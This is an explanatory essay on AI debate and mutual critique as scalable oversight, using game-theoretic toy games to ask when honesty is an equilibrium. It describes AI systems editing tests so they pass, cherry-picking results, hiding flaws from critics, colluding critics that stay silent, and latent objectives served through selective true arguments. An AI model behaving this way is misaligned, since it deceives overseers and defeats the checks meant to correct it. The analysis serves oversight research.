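# Can debate and mutual critique between AI systems guarantee honest outcomes?

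## What are debate and mutual critique, and what would a guarantee of honesty be?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one defends a claim that the other attacks, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) decides who wins. Mutual critique is the broader category, covering any arrangement in which AI systems earn reward for finding faults in one another's output or for scoring it. Researchers study both as part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

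The difficulty comes from how developers train these systems. A model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, sorts tasks by what a human can contribute to the scoring. For some tasks, a person can show the machine what to do. For others, a person can't do the task but can recognise success. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip joint by joint, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For still others, a person can look at the finished answer and not know whether it is any good.

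In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social-science study. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build its analysis around the most surprising one. The finished paper could look fine, and if the judge rewards it, training reinforces this cherry-picking. Li and colleagues point out that something similar already happens in software, where models in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass.

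Debate relies on the assumption that a judge can recognise such a flaw once an opponent with an incentive to find it points it out, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

### Two exchanges, move by move

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and another, Bob, answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska looks better. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

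The judge picks a winner, and each agent is trained to maximise its own chance of winning. The agents get no reward for a balanced survey of beaches and summer temperatures. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer. Neither agent has to lie, because both may open with the same answer. After training, a user needs only the opening answer, since the debate was meant to shape how the agents open.

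*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange between an author and a critic. The author submits a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function through that input and argues that the value is right. The critic picks a single step of the trace, a call to an outside library, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the version running in production differs from the documented one. The judge can then settle who was right by looking up the production version.

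In the formal version of the game, the judge's verdict is a number between −1 and 1. The author receives that number and the critic receives its negative. The author therefore scores well by producing work that holds up under criticism, and the critic scores well by finding a real fault. To reach a verdict, the judge had to understand only one fact about one library.

Some critique schemes work differently. In peer prediction, for instance, an agent's reward depends on how well its report helps predict other agents' reports, and nobody needs to know the true answer.

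### The vocabulary of games

A *strategy* is a complete plan of play, such as "submit only code that I have tested, and defend each function by tracing it". A *payoff* is what a player receives at the end, such as +1 for a win. A game is *zero-sum* when the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as when the author gets +1 and the critic gets −1. An *honest strategy* is to give the answer the player believes is correct, and to support or attack claims only as the protocol prescribes.

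The other terms are easiest to explain with a toy debate. Alice knows the right answer to a question and chooses whether to give it or a false one. Bob chooses whether to inspect her answer or accept it without checking. The entries are Alice's payoffs, and Bob receives the negative of each.

| | Bob inspects | Bob waves it through |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers truly | +1 | +1 |
| Alice answers falsely | −1 | +1 |

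One strategy *strictly dominates* another when it earns more whatever the opponent does. It *weakly dominates* when it never earns less and sometimes earns more. In the toy debate, truth weakly dominates falsehood because Alice earns more by telling the truth if Bob inspects and the same if he doesn't. If the judge caught a quarter of unchallenged lies, the bottom-right entry would fall to +0.5 and truth would strictly dominate. A *dominant* strategy does at least as well as every alternative against every opponent. That definition allows ties, so a proof that honesty is dominant doesn't show that a liar must do worse.

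A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is a Nash equilibrium for Alice to answer truly and Bob to inspect, since Alice can't do better than +1 and Bob gets −1 either way.

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other, the follower, will see it and make the best reply. Suppose Alice can hide a false step in either half of a proof and Bob has time to read only one half. No fixed reading plan lets Bob catch every lie, but if he knows which half Alice uses, he will catch her every time. She therefore does best to commit to a proof with no false step.

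*Completeness* and *soundness* are properties of the protocol as a whole. A protocol is complete if an honest defender of a true claim wins. In code review, for example, the author of a correct pull request can beat any critic, no matter how deceptive. A protocol is sound if a defender of a false claim loses to a competent opponent, so the author of a broken pull request can't beat a competent critic. A judge who always sides with the author gives completeness, and one who always sides with the critic gives soundness, so either property is easy to get alone, but it is hard to get both from one set of rules.

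These guarantees also differ in how many questions they cover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness on average over a distribution of questions, which allows errors on a small fraction of them. Li and colleagues aim for a worst-case guarantee that holds for every question.

### What each guarantee asks a player to believe

Alice will play honestly if she expects honesty to give her the best outcome. The kind of guarantee determines how much she must know about Bob to expect this.

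If Alice has a dominant strategy, she doesn't need to believe anything about Bob. In the toy debate, telling the truth never leaves her worse off than lying, whether Bob is brilliant, lazy or broken. She does need to understand her own payoffs, which depend on how the judge behaves.

Now make lies more persuasive than truths when nobody looks closely:

| | Bob inspects | Bob waves it through |
|---|---|---|
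| Alice answers truly | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Alice answers falsely | −1 | +1 |

Truth no longer dominates, because when Bob doesn't inspect, Alice gets 1 for lying and 0.8 for telling the truth. But Bob has a strictly dominant strategy, which is to inspect. If Alice is truthful, he loses 0.6 by inspecting instead of 0.8, and if she lies, he wins 1 instead of losing 1. If Alice believes that Bob is rational, she can delete the right-hand column, and truth is her better choice in what remains. Her honesty took two rounds of deletion and depended on one belief about Bob. In a bigger game, a third round would depend on her belief that Bob believes she is rational. In general, k rounds of deletion need k levels of rationality, counting the player's own as the first.

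Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a trained agent can discover the first round of eliminating dominated actions from its own rewards, since a dominated action scores worse against every opponent the agent has met. It can't discover the next round that way, because that round depends on the other agent's incentives.

If the rounds run without limit, the assumption becomes common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Even this doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) contains a game in which four combinations of strategies survive every round and none of them is an equilibrium. In matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one wants the coins to match while the other wants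 them to differ, no strategies are deleted, because every choice is reasonable given some guess about the opponent.

In an equilibrium, each player's guess about the other is also correct. According to *Proof-theoretic Analysis of Rationality for Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2010), the standard account of Nash equilibrium in terms of belief requires players to know one another's strategy choices, while repeated deletion of dominated strategies does not. *Rationality and correctness in n-player games* (2022) recounts a 1995 result by the economists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger that weakens this requirement for two-person games. Roughly, it is enough that each player knows that the other is rational and knows what the other expects. They don't need common knowledge of rationality, in which each also knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. But each player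 still has to be right about this particular opponent, and reasoning about rational opponents in general can't ensure that.

This problem is less severe in two-player zero-sum games, where a Nash equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent, as Garrido-Merchán explains. In the second toy debate, telling the truth guarantees Alice at least 0.6 whatever kind of opponent Bob is, so honesty is safe even if she knows nothing about him, but it isn't always her best choice. If she is convinced that Bob is lazy, she expects 1 from lying and 0.8 from telling the truth, so she will lie, and if she is right about him, the lie will succeed.

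A Stackelberg guarantee demands the most of the follower, Bob. His winning reply may depend on Alice's strategy "in a potentially complicated way", as Li and colleagues put it, so he needs to know what she does. Alice has to expect that he will find the reply. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, constructing Bob's strategy involves playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which works only once her strategy is fixed. A developer can arrange this in training by holding one model fixed while the other adapts to it.

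### Three claims about honest equilibria

"Honesty is an equilibrium of debate" can mean several things, and the weakest reading guarantees very little. If Bob couldn't find the flaw in the first toy debate even when he inspected, Alice would earn +1 in all four cells. Honest play would still be an equilibrium, because neither player would gain by leaving it, but so would lying.

A more useful claim is that *every* equilibrium is honest. Irving and colleagues hope that in all Nash equilibria, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a successful protocol as one where every equilibrium of the game leads the answering agent to correct answers on almost all questions. In the original toy debate, completeness and soundness together are enough for this. A truthful Alice always wins and Bob beats every false answer if he inspects, so any strategy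 that sometimes lies guarantees Alice less than the truth would. Such a strategy can't be part of an equilibrium, because in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium strategy guarantees the player as much as any strategy can.

But when Alice always tells the truth, Bob gets −1 whether he inspects or not. They are therefore also in equilibrium if he accepts everything without inspecting it.

That idle Bob is a problem for the remaining claim, that training reaches an honest equilibrium and stays there. Irving and colleagues warn that agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose when training next happens to produce a dishonest agent. They separately hope that self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself, finds approximate equilibria and remains stable around them. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the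 paper, Amodei and Irving say they have no guarantee of reaching optimal play or correct statements.

Garrido-Merchán traces much of the confusion to how game theorists and machine-learning researchers treat an equilibrium. Game theorists treat it as a consistency condition for an account of rational agents, without claiming that anyone will reach it. Machine-learning researchers treat it as the target that an algorithm should converge to. Nash equilibrium works well as a consistency condition but badly as a target, because a game may have many equilibria with different payoffs and the usual improvement steps need not lead to any of them. Applying a theorem about equilibria to a trained model therefore requires a separate argument about the training.

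Li and colleagues expect dominant-strategy protocols to be much more stable and tractable to train than Stackelberg ones. That is plausible, since an agent with a dominant strategy doesn't have to adapt as its opponent changes, but their theorems don't establish what happens in practice. The question is still open, and *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks for work on how well alignment proposals hold up when the equilibrium concept changes, and on the assumptions under which debate protocols fail.

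### A correct verdict and an honest agent

So far, agents have been scored by whether their answers are right, but honesty depends on whether a speaker's statements match its beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls a system dishonest when it states something it "believes" to be false, and merely incompetent when it states a falsehood that it takes to be true. When researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true, they have no operational definition of honesty.

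An honest system could systematically state falsehoods, which *Truthful AI* (2021) gives as one reason why enforcing honesty alone would probably be insufficient. A dishonest system could also win a debate by accidentally stating the truth, if it holds a mistaken belief and lies about it.

This wasn't visible in the toy debate because we stipulated that Alice knows the answer. The theorems in the formal work are about correct answers, where correctness ultimately depends on human judgment of the simplest sub-claims. To prove completeness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly assume that some agent in the permitted class can answer every sub-question into which the problem breaks down, and so in some sense "knows" the solution. For such an agent, the correct answer is the one it believes, but the two may differ for an agent that can't answer the sub-questions.

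A correct verdict also reveals little about an agent's goals. If truth wins debates, an agent that cares only about winning will give the judge the same truthful transcript as one that cares about the truth. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, distinguish an agent's task objective, which in a debate is to win, from a latent objective, meaning anything else it pursues through the exchange. Usually many different arguments would win the same debate, so the agent can choose which true facts to mention, and how to frame and order them, to serve its latent objective. For example, the author of a flawless pull request might win a correct verdict using only true statements, but choose those statements to make the judge trust a particular outside library.

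## How many steps of reasoning about the other AI does honesty need?

In the second toy debate, where lying earned Alice a higher reward than telling the truth if Bob didn't inspect, her honesty required two rounds of deletion and one belief about Bob. Other schemes require more rounds, and therefore more layers of belief. A developer can test fairly directly whether a model responds to its own rewards, but testing what it believes about another model's beliefs is much harder. The number of rounds is therefore a rough measure of how much a guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to test.

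### What each round assumes

Shi and Naumov (2024), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, work through the steps of reasoning in a guessing game. Three players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. Each player's target is two thirds of the average of the other two numbers, and whoever lands closest wins. Even if both opponents pick 10, the target is only 6⅔, so 7 is always closer to it than 8, 9 or 10. A rational player can rule out those three numbers without believing anything about the opponents. A player who also believes that the opponents are rational expects neither to pick above 7, which makes the target at most 4⅔ and rules out 6 and 7 too.

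| Round | Numbers left | What a rational player must believe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 7 | Nothing about the others |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | The others are rational |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | The others also believe that their opponents are rational |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | One more layer of belief |
| 5 | 1 | One more again |

Halpern and Pass (2019) define these levels exactly in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*. Every player is 0-level rational. A player is (k+1)-level rational if it plays a best response to its own beliefs and knows that all the other players are k-level rational. They use "knows" loosely, since the player could be mistaken.

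One unreliable participant is enough to stop the process early. Suppose the third player in the guessing game picks numbers arbitrarily, and the other two know this. They can still rule out guessing above 7 themselves, but they can never rule out a 10 from the third player. Shi and Naumov show that these two players can't narrow their own guesses further than the range 1 to 5.

The players must also know one another's payoffs to tell which of the opponent's strategies to delete, and they must be able to recognize a dominated strategy. Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, points out that this is hard when there are many actions, or when the better strategy is a random mixture. In a small example from Garrido-Merchán, action A yields 4 or 0 depending on the opponent's move, action B yields the reverse, and action C always yields 1. Neither A nor B beats C against both moves, but a coin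 flip between A and B averages 2 against either, so C is strictly dominated. A player who only compared actions in pairs would miss this.

### When the order of deletion matters

In a finite game, the order of deleting strictly dominated strategies does not affect which strategies remain. A strictly dominated strategy still earns less than the strategy that dominates it after some of the opponent's options are deleted. If the dominating strategy has also been deleted, whatever dominated it also dominates the original strategy. A strategy that can be deleted now can therefore still be deleted later.

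Weak dominance is more fragile. A weakly dominated strategy might do worse against only one of the opponent's options and tie against all the rest. If that option is deleted first, the strategy ties against everything left, so there is no longer a reason to delete it.

This already happens in the first toy debate, where truth weakly dominates falsehood for Alice and inspecting weakly dominates accepting the answer unchecked for Bob. If we first eliminate Bob's option of accepting the answer unchecked, falsehood becomes strictly worse than truth for Alice, and only truth and inspection remain. If we first eliminate Alice's option of lying, Bob gets −1 whatever he does, so both his options remain. Alice is honest in either case, but only the first order guarantees that Bob inspects.

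Honesty itself can depend on the order too. Take two reviewers who have each noticed a flaw, and who each either report it or rubber-stamp the work. Both earn 1 if at least one of them reports it, and both earn 0 otherwise. (The payoffs come from a game in Garrido-Merchán, and the story about reviewers is added here.)

| | Reviewer 2 reports | Reviewer 2 rubber-stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 reports | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
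| Reviewer 1 rubber-stamps | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Reporting weakly dominates rubber-stamping for both reviewers. If we delete rubber-stamping for Reviewer 1 first, Reviewer 2 earns 1 whether it reports or rubber-stamps, so it may do either. If we start with Reviewer 2, Reviewer 1 may do either. We can conclude that both reviewers report the flaw only if we delete rubber-stamping for both at once.

It is also a puzzle what a player could believe that would justify repeated weak deletion. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, recount the economist David Pearce's result that a strategy is not strictly dominated exactly when it is a best response to some belief about the opponent. It is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best response to a belief that gives every one of the opponent's strategies positive probability. So a player who deletes a weakly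 dominated strategy treats all of the opponent's strategies as possible, but in the next round has to treat some of them as impossible. The economist Larry Samuelson raised this objection, and there are several replies. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, for example, let the deleted strategies keep an infinitesimal probability. In their 2019 paper, Halpern and Pass give each player a "plan of retreat", in which it believes that its opponents are k-level rational, or if that turns out to be false, that they are (k−1)-level rational, and so on down.

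These replies make repeated weak deletion coherent, but they require very finely graded beliefs, and it isn't clear that anything in a trained model would correspond to them. Making the dominance strict is simpler. If each reviewer gets an extra 0.1 for reporting the flaw, a reviewer gets 1.1 for reporting, whatever the other reviewer does, and at most 1 for rubber-stamping. The order of deletion then no longer matters, and neither reviewer needs a belief about the other.

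### An author and a critic

The next example game uses invented numbers. An author either does a piece of work honestly or lies by hiding a flaw in it. The author gets 0 points for honesty, gains 1 for an undetected lie and loses 3 for a caught lie. A critic chooses whether to check the work. A critic who checks loses 0.3 points and finds a flaw, if there is one, with probability 0.6. The critic gains 2 points for each flaw found.

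If the author lies and the critic checks, the author expects 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, and the critic expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The full table, with the author's payoff first, is:

| | Critic checks | Critic skips |
|---|---|---|
| Author is honest | 0, −0.3 | 0, 0 |
| Author lies | −1.4, 0.9 | 1, 0 |

The author does better by lying if the critic skips checking, and by being honest if the critic checks. The critic does better by checking if the author lies, and by skipping if the author is honest. Neither has a dominated strategy, so deleting dominated strategies rules nothing out. The author might believe that the critic is rational, that the critic believes the author is rational, and so on for a thousand layers, and still have no reason to rule out lying.

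The game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Each player's probabilities must leave the *other* player indifferent, since a player with a clear preference wouldn't randomise. If the author lies with probability p, the critic expects 1.2p − 0.3 from checking and 0 from skipping, which are equal when p = 0.25. If the critic checks with probability q, the author expects 1 − 2.4q from lying and 0 from honesty, which are equal when q is about 0.42. So in equilibrium the author lies 25% of the time and the critic checks about 42% of the time. Since a check misses 40% of flaws, the critic catches only a quarter of the lies, and about 19% of everything the author submits is an undetected lie.

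Punishing lies more harshly doesn't reduce lying in equilibrium. Suppose the penalty for a caught lie rises from 3 to 9. The author now expects −5 from lying to a critic who checks, so the critic can check less often, only one time in six, and still keep the author indifferent between lying and being honest. The author still lies 25% of the time, because that rate depends only on the critic's payoffs.

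What does help is giving the critic a reason to check that doesn't depend on the author. Suppose the developer plants known errors in a share s of the outputs before the critic sees them, and pays the critic 2 for finding those as well. The critic can't tell a planted error from a lie, and the author isn't charged for planted errors. If the author is perfectly honest, checking now earns the critic 1.2s − 0.3 per output, which is positive as soon as s is above 25%. At 30%, the critic's payoffs are:

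| | Critic checks | Critic skips |
|---|---|---|
| Author is honest | 0.06 | 0 |
| Author lies | 0.9 | 0 |

Checking now strictly dominates skipping, so the first round of deletion removes skipping. With skipping gone, the author gets −1.4 for lying and 0 for honesty, so the second round removes lying.

Honesty needs two levels of rationality. The critic must be rational, which in this game only means responding to its own payoffs. The author must be rational and believe that the critic is too. Neither player needs a belief about the other's beliefs. The author must also know roughly what the critic's payoffs are and not badly underestimate the critic's ability.

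The 25% threshold equals the old rate of lying because checking is worthwhile for the critic when at least a quarter of the outputs contain a flaw, whoever introduced it. Below that threshold, each planted error replaces one lie, so if the developer plants errors in only 10% of outputs, the author still lies in another 15% in equilibrium.

The developer can undo the errors planted in more than a quarter of the outputs, because it knows where they are. It can also plant fewer by offering a larger reward for finding a planted error than for finding a real one. With a reward of 10 per planted error, checking is dominant once the share of outputs with planted errors exceeds 5%, because 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.3. This depends on the planted errors looking like the author's own, because a critic who could recognise them at a glance would collect the rewards and skip everything else.

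### A long chain with small fines

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades under the name of implementation theory, which asks how to write the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about the outcome the designer wants. The players know the facts that determine the right outcome, but the designer doesn't. Abreu and Matsushima (1992) proved in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* that with three or more players, and under very weak restrictions, a designer can implement almost any rule linking the facts to an outcome through repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. "Virtual" means that the intended outcome occurs with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, but not exactly 1.

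Here is a simplified version with three reviewers, again with invented numbers. All three know whether a piece of code is faulty, and each of them would gain at most 1 from getting the wrong verdict. Each reviewer submits an opening report and then votes on the same question in 100 separate ballots. The developer draws one ballot at random, and its majority decides the verdict. A lie in any one ballot is therefore worth at most 0.01. The payments are as follows:

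- The developer investigates a few pieces of code thoroughly, chosen at random, and rewards reviewers whose opening reports were right. Averaged over all the code, this reward is worth more than all the fines below put together.
- Whoever is first to vote against the majority of the opening reports pays a fine of 0.02. If several reviewers do so in the same ballot, each of them pays.
- Every vote against that majority also costs a token 0.0001.

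The first round of deletion removes false opening reports, because the reward for a true one outweighs anything a reviewer could gain by lying there. The second round removes lies in ballot 1, because telling the truth there is strictly better whether or not another reviewer lies. If another reviewer does lie in that ballot, switching from a lie to the truth saves the fine of 0.02 and gives up at most 0.01. If the other two tell the truth, they outvote the lie, so the reviewer who lied gains nothing and pays the token fine.

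Once lies in ballot 1 are ruled out, the same argument rules them out in ballot 2, then ballot 3, and so on. Every reviewer wants to start lying one ballot after somebody else does, and each round of deletion removes the earliest ballot in which anyone could start. After 101 rounds, everybody tells the truth on every ballot and nobody pays a fine. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) uses the same device with at least three agents. Each round controls a small part of the outcome, and no agent wants to be the first to deviate.

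The designer can make the fines as small as they like, but smaller fines require a longer chain of reasoning. The fine has to exceed the gain from lying in one ballot, which shrinks as ballots are added, so a fine of 0.02 needs more than 50 ballots and a fine of 0.002 needs more than 500. Each ballot adds a round of deletion, and so another level of belief. In the author-and-critic game, the author needed to believe that the critic was rational, whereas here a reviewer's reason for telling the truth in the last ballot depends on a hundred layers of belief about the other reviewers.

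The original mechanism starts the chain with lotteries instead of an investigation. The designer occasionally lets a player's report pick a lottery, and arranges the lotteries so that each player prefers the one that matches the truth. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) explain in *Correlated equilibrium implementation* that this assumes players' preferences change with the facts. That is reasonable for buyers and sellers, whose private valuations are the facts in question, but less so for AI reviewers. If a model's only preference is for more reward, that preference is the same whether or not the code is faulty, so a developer would probably need spot checks, or some other independent source of truth, to start the chain.

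The result also assumes complete information, where all the players know all the relevant facts. If each player knows only some of them, Abreu and Matsushima's approach needs two further conditions, according to Kunimoto and Serrano (2010). One is incentive compatibility, which means that no player gains by misreporting what it knows when the others are truthful. The other is "measurability", which means roughly that the intended outcome may depend only on differences in information that affect what the players want. Complete information is a strong assumption for AI oversight, where one model often can't find a flaw that another has hidden.

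Abreu and Matsushima's later paper *Exact Implementation* (1994) achieved exact rather than "virtual" implementation, again with arbitrarily small fines and three or more players, but had to switch to weak deletion. The result of weak deletion can depend on the order in which players delete strategies, so the paper built mechanisms that give the same result in any order.

### Do people follow the chain?

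Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal were not convinced by the long deductions that the 1992 mechanisms require. They objected that repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies is a controversial way to predict what players will do in the games these mechanisms create. In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) answered that conventional decision theory already accepts this kind of iterative reasoning. The critics had also cited paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality, but Abreu and Matsushima replied that these don't justify playing deleted strategies in a mechanism where everyone moves at once.

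Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas tested this question in the laboratory in 1996, using two simple coordination games. Each game had one equilibrium that stood out as the obvious choice, and the experimenters used an Abreu-Matsushima mechanism to steer people to the other one. In theory, only the targeted outcome should have survived deletion. Some choices matched it, but more matched the obvious equilibrium. Where the target was both worse for the players and riskier, strengthening the mechanism had the opposite of the intended effect.

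This was a hard test because the mechanism had to pull people away from an attractive alternative. A similar mechanism might do better if the truth is itself the obvious thing to report. But the experiment shows that a proof about repeated deletion poorly predicts what people do when something else in the game catches their attention. Simulated learners also struggle with this kind of design. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, they needed about 5,000 iterations in a mechanism in the spirit of Abreu and Matsushima's, compared with about 200 in the mechanism Banerjee and colleagues proposed.

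A *level-k model* describes players who stop reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent, and the model usually has it choose at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Garrido-Merchán works through a version of the guessing game in which players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and aim for two thirds of the average. Level 0 averages 50, so level 1 picks about 33, level 2 about 22, level 3 about 15 and level 4 about 10. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0. In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one directly below.

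A few steps of reasoning would leave most of the 100 ballots unprotected against lying. A reviewer who carries out ten rounds of deletion has ruled out lying in the opening report and the first nine ballots. Those rounds don't rule out lying in the other 91 ballots, which decide 91% of the verdicts.

In the original author-and-critic game, without planted errors, more reasoning doesn't even push consistently in the direction of honesty. Suppose that at level 0 the author lies half the time and the critic checks half the time. The higher levels then play as follows:

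| Level | Author | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | Checks |
| 2 | Honest | Skips |
| 3 | Lies | Skips |
| 4 | Lies | Checks |
| 5 | Honest | Checks |
| 6 | Honest | Skips |

A level-1 author is honest because lying to a critic who checks half the time has an average payoff of −0.2. A level-2 critic expects that honesty and stops checking, so a level-3 author lies, and the pattern repeats every four levels. Learning that the author is "a more sophisticated reasoner" therefore would not help an overseer predict whether it lies.

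With planted errors in 30% of outputs, the cycle disappears. Checking is then the critic's best choice whatever the author does, so the critic checks at every level from 1 upwards and the author is honest at every level from 2 upwards. This holds whatever we assume about level 0. For example, if level-0 critics never checked, a level-1 author would lie, but a level-2 author would still be honest.

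A trained model's level may depend more on the training procedure than on the model. Garrido-Merchán notes that training against a frozen opponent produces a level-1 policy by construction, and training against that policy produces a level-2 policy. In the game with planted errors, a developer could therefore train the critic until it checks, freeze it, and then train the author against it. The author would benefit from the second round of deletion without having to reason about the critic.

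### Mechanisms that need only one layer of belief

Long chains of reasoning aren't always necessary. *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1995) identifies "separability" conditions under which two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies are enough, even though players have private information. Players choose from a small set of messages, which doesn't grow as the designer demands a closer approximation to the intended outcome. In an Abreu-Matsushima mechanism, a closer approximation can require more rounds of deletion.

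Börgers and Li (2018) turned this idea into a general definition in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*. A mechanism is *strategically simple* if each player can find an optimal strategy using only a belief about the other players' preferences and certainty that the other players are rational. Beliefs of this kind are called first-order beliefs. A player's beliefs about the others' beliefs make no difference to what the player should do. Every mechanism with dominant strategies is strategically simple, and so are many mechanisms without them.

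Their main example is a seller and a buyer of a single object. Under a posted price, the designer sets a price and the two either trade at it or don't. Both players have a dominant strategy, but the rule can prevent trades that would benefit both. Suppose the seller would accept 20 and the buyer would pay 50. If the price is 60, they don't trade. Under a *price cap*, the seller may lower the price before the buyer decides, and if she lowers it to 45, they trade. The buyer's choice is still trivial, since he should accept any price up to what the object is worth to him. The seller needs to estimate the buyer's valuation and trust him to accept a good offer, but she doesn't need to know what he thinks about her.

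In a double auction, where the buyer and seller name their prices at the same time, the seller's best price depends on what the buyer will bid. His bid depends on what he expects her to ask, and so on through potentially infinitely many layers.

Strategic simplicity is close to solvability in two rounds of deletion, where the first round removes weakly dominated strategies and the second removes strictly dominated ones. Börgers and Li require slightly less, since a player may have several strategies left after the two rounds, as long as at least one is optimal whichever of the remaining strategies the others use. Börgers and Li acknowledge that stopping at one layer of belief is somewhat arbitrary, and that one could define a class of mechanisms that needs two layers.

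The author-and-critic game with planted errors has the same structure as the price cap. The critic, like the buyer, has a dominant strategy. The author, like the seller, has to know the other side's payoffs and be certain that it is rational.

In *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007) instead fix only the first-order beliefs that players may hold about one another's payoffs, and ask for a mechanism that works whatever the higher-order beliefs are. Such a mechanism exists for almost every environment with at least three alternatives, provided the intended outcome is incentive compatible. The designer has to assume much less about the players' information, but the players still reach the outcome by repeatedly deleting strategies.

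Börgers and Li prove that strategic simplicity limits what a mechanism can achieve. Once each player's ranking of the possible outcomes is fixed and everyone's weakly dominated strategies are set aside, a strategically simple mechanism has a "local dictator", a player whose every remaining strategy settles the outcome on its own. Only that player's beliefs and strengths of preference can then influence the result. No strategically simple mechanism can always choose the outcome with the greatest total benefit to the players, for example, because that depends on how strongly each of them cares. The theorem assumes that the designer wants the mechanism to work for a wide range of preferences and beliefs, so it needn't apply where a developer sets the rewards and knows exactly what they are.

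A local dictator isn't necessarily bad for oversight. With planted errors, the critic's only undominated strategy is to check, so the author is the local dictator and the outcome depends only on whether it lies. The developer then has to consider only one model's beliefs instead of two. The scheme would be harder to rely on if the critic also had to make a judgment about the author, such as when deciding which half of a long proof to read, because its best choice would then depend on where it expected the author to hide a flaw.

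## What if the AIs are wrong about each other's abilities or goals?

In the author-and-critic game with planted errors, reaching honesty took two rounds of deleting strategies. After the first, the critic checks regardless of what the author does. After the second, the author tells the truth because it expects the critic to check, and that expectation could be wrong.

If the author thinks the critic will catch a lie with probability d, it expects (1 − d) × 1 − d × 3 = 1 − 4d from lying and 0 from honesty. Lying therefore looks worthwhile whenever d is below 25%. The author acts on its own estimate of d, while its actual earnings depend on the true rate:

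| True catch rate | What the author believes | What it expects from a lie | What it does | What a lie would really earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The critic catches 60% | −1.4 | Honest | −1.4 |
| 60% | The critic catches 20% | +0.2 | Lies | −1.4 |
| 60% | The critic is an ally and will stay silent | +1 | Lies | −1.4 |
| 10% | The critic catches 60% | −1.4 | Honest | +0.6 |

An author that is sure the critic is an ally lies however high the critic's catch rate is, because it expects the critic to keep quiet about any flaws it finds. If the author is unsure, a better critic does help. The author stays honest if its estimate of the probability that the critic is not an ally, multiplied by the catch rate, is above 25%. With a catch rate of 60%, the author stays honest if it thinks there is at most a 58% chance that the critic is an ally. With a catch rate of 90%, that limit rises to 72%.

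In the last row, the mistake works in the developer's favour. The critic could hardly catch anything, but the author avoids lying because it overestimates the critic.

### Which rounds each mistake breaks

A mistake about *ability* changes the payoffs a player reasons with. If the author believes the catch rate is 20%, the −1.4 in its table becomes +0.2. Lying then earns more than honesty whether or not the critic checks, so the author deletes honesty in the first round.

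The critic can also be wrong about its own ability. When the author is honest and 30% of outputs contain planted errors, checking earns the critic an average of 2 × d × 0.3 − 0.3 per output, where d is the share of flaws it catches. This is positive only if d is above 50%. A critic that catches 60% of flaws but believes it catches 40% expects to lose 0.06 on each check. It then no longer sees checking as dominant, so the author loses its reason to be honest.

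A mistake about *goals* doesn't affect the first round, where the critic still has a dominant strategy and still checks. But the author predicts the critic's choice from the wrong payoffs. If it mistakes the critic for an ally that loses something by reporting a lie, it concludes that silence is the critic's dominant strategy, so it deletes the column in which the critic checks and keeps the wrong one. Every round from the second onwards can fail this way, because each builds on a prediction about the opponent.

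A mistake about what the other player *believes* usually causes harm later. In this game, the critic's choice doesn't depend on its opinion of the author, so the author can be completely wrong about that opinion and still be honest. The one exception is that the author has to think the critic knows about the planted errors. If it thinks nobody told the critic, it may expect the critic to trust it and skip the check.

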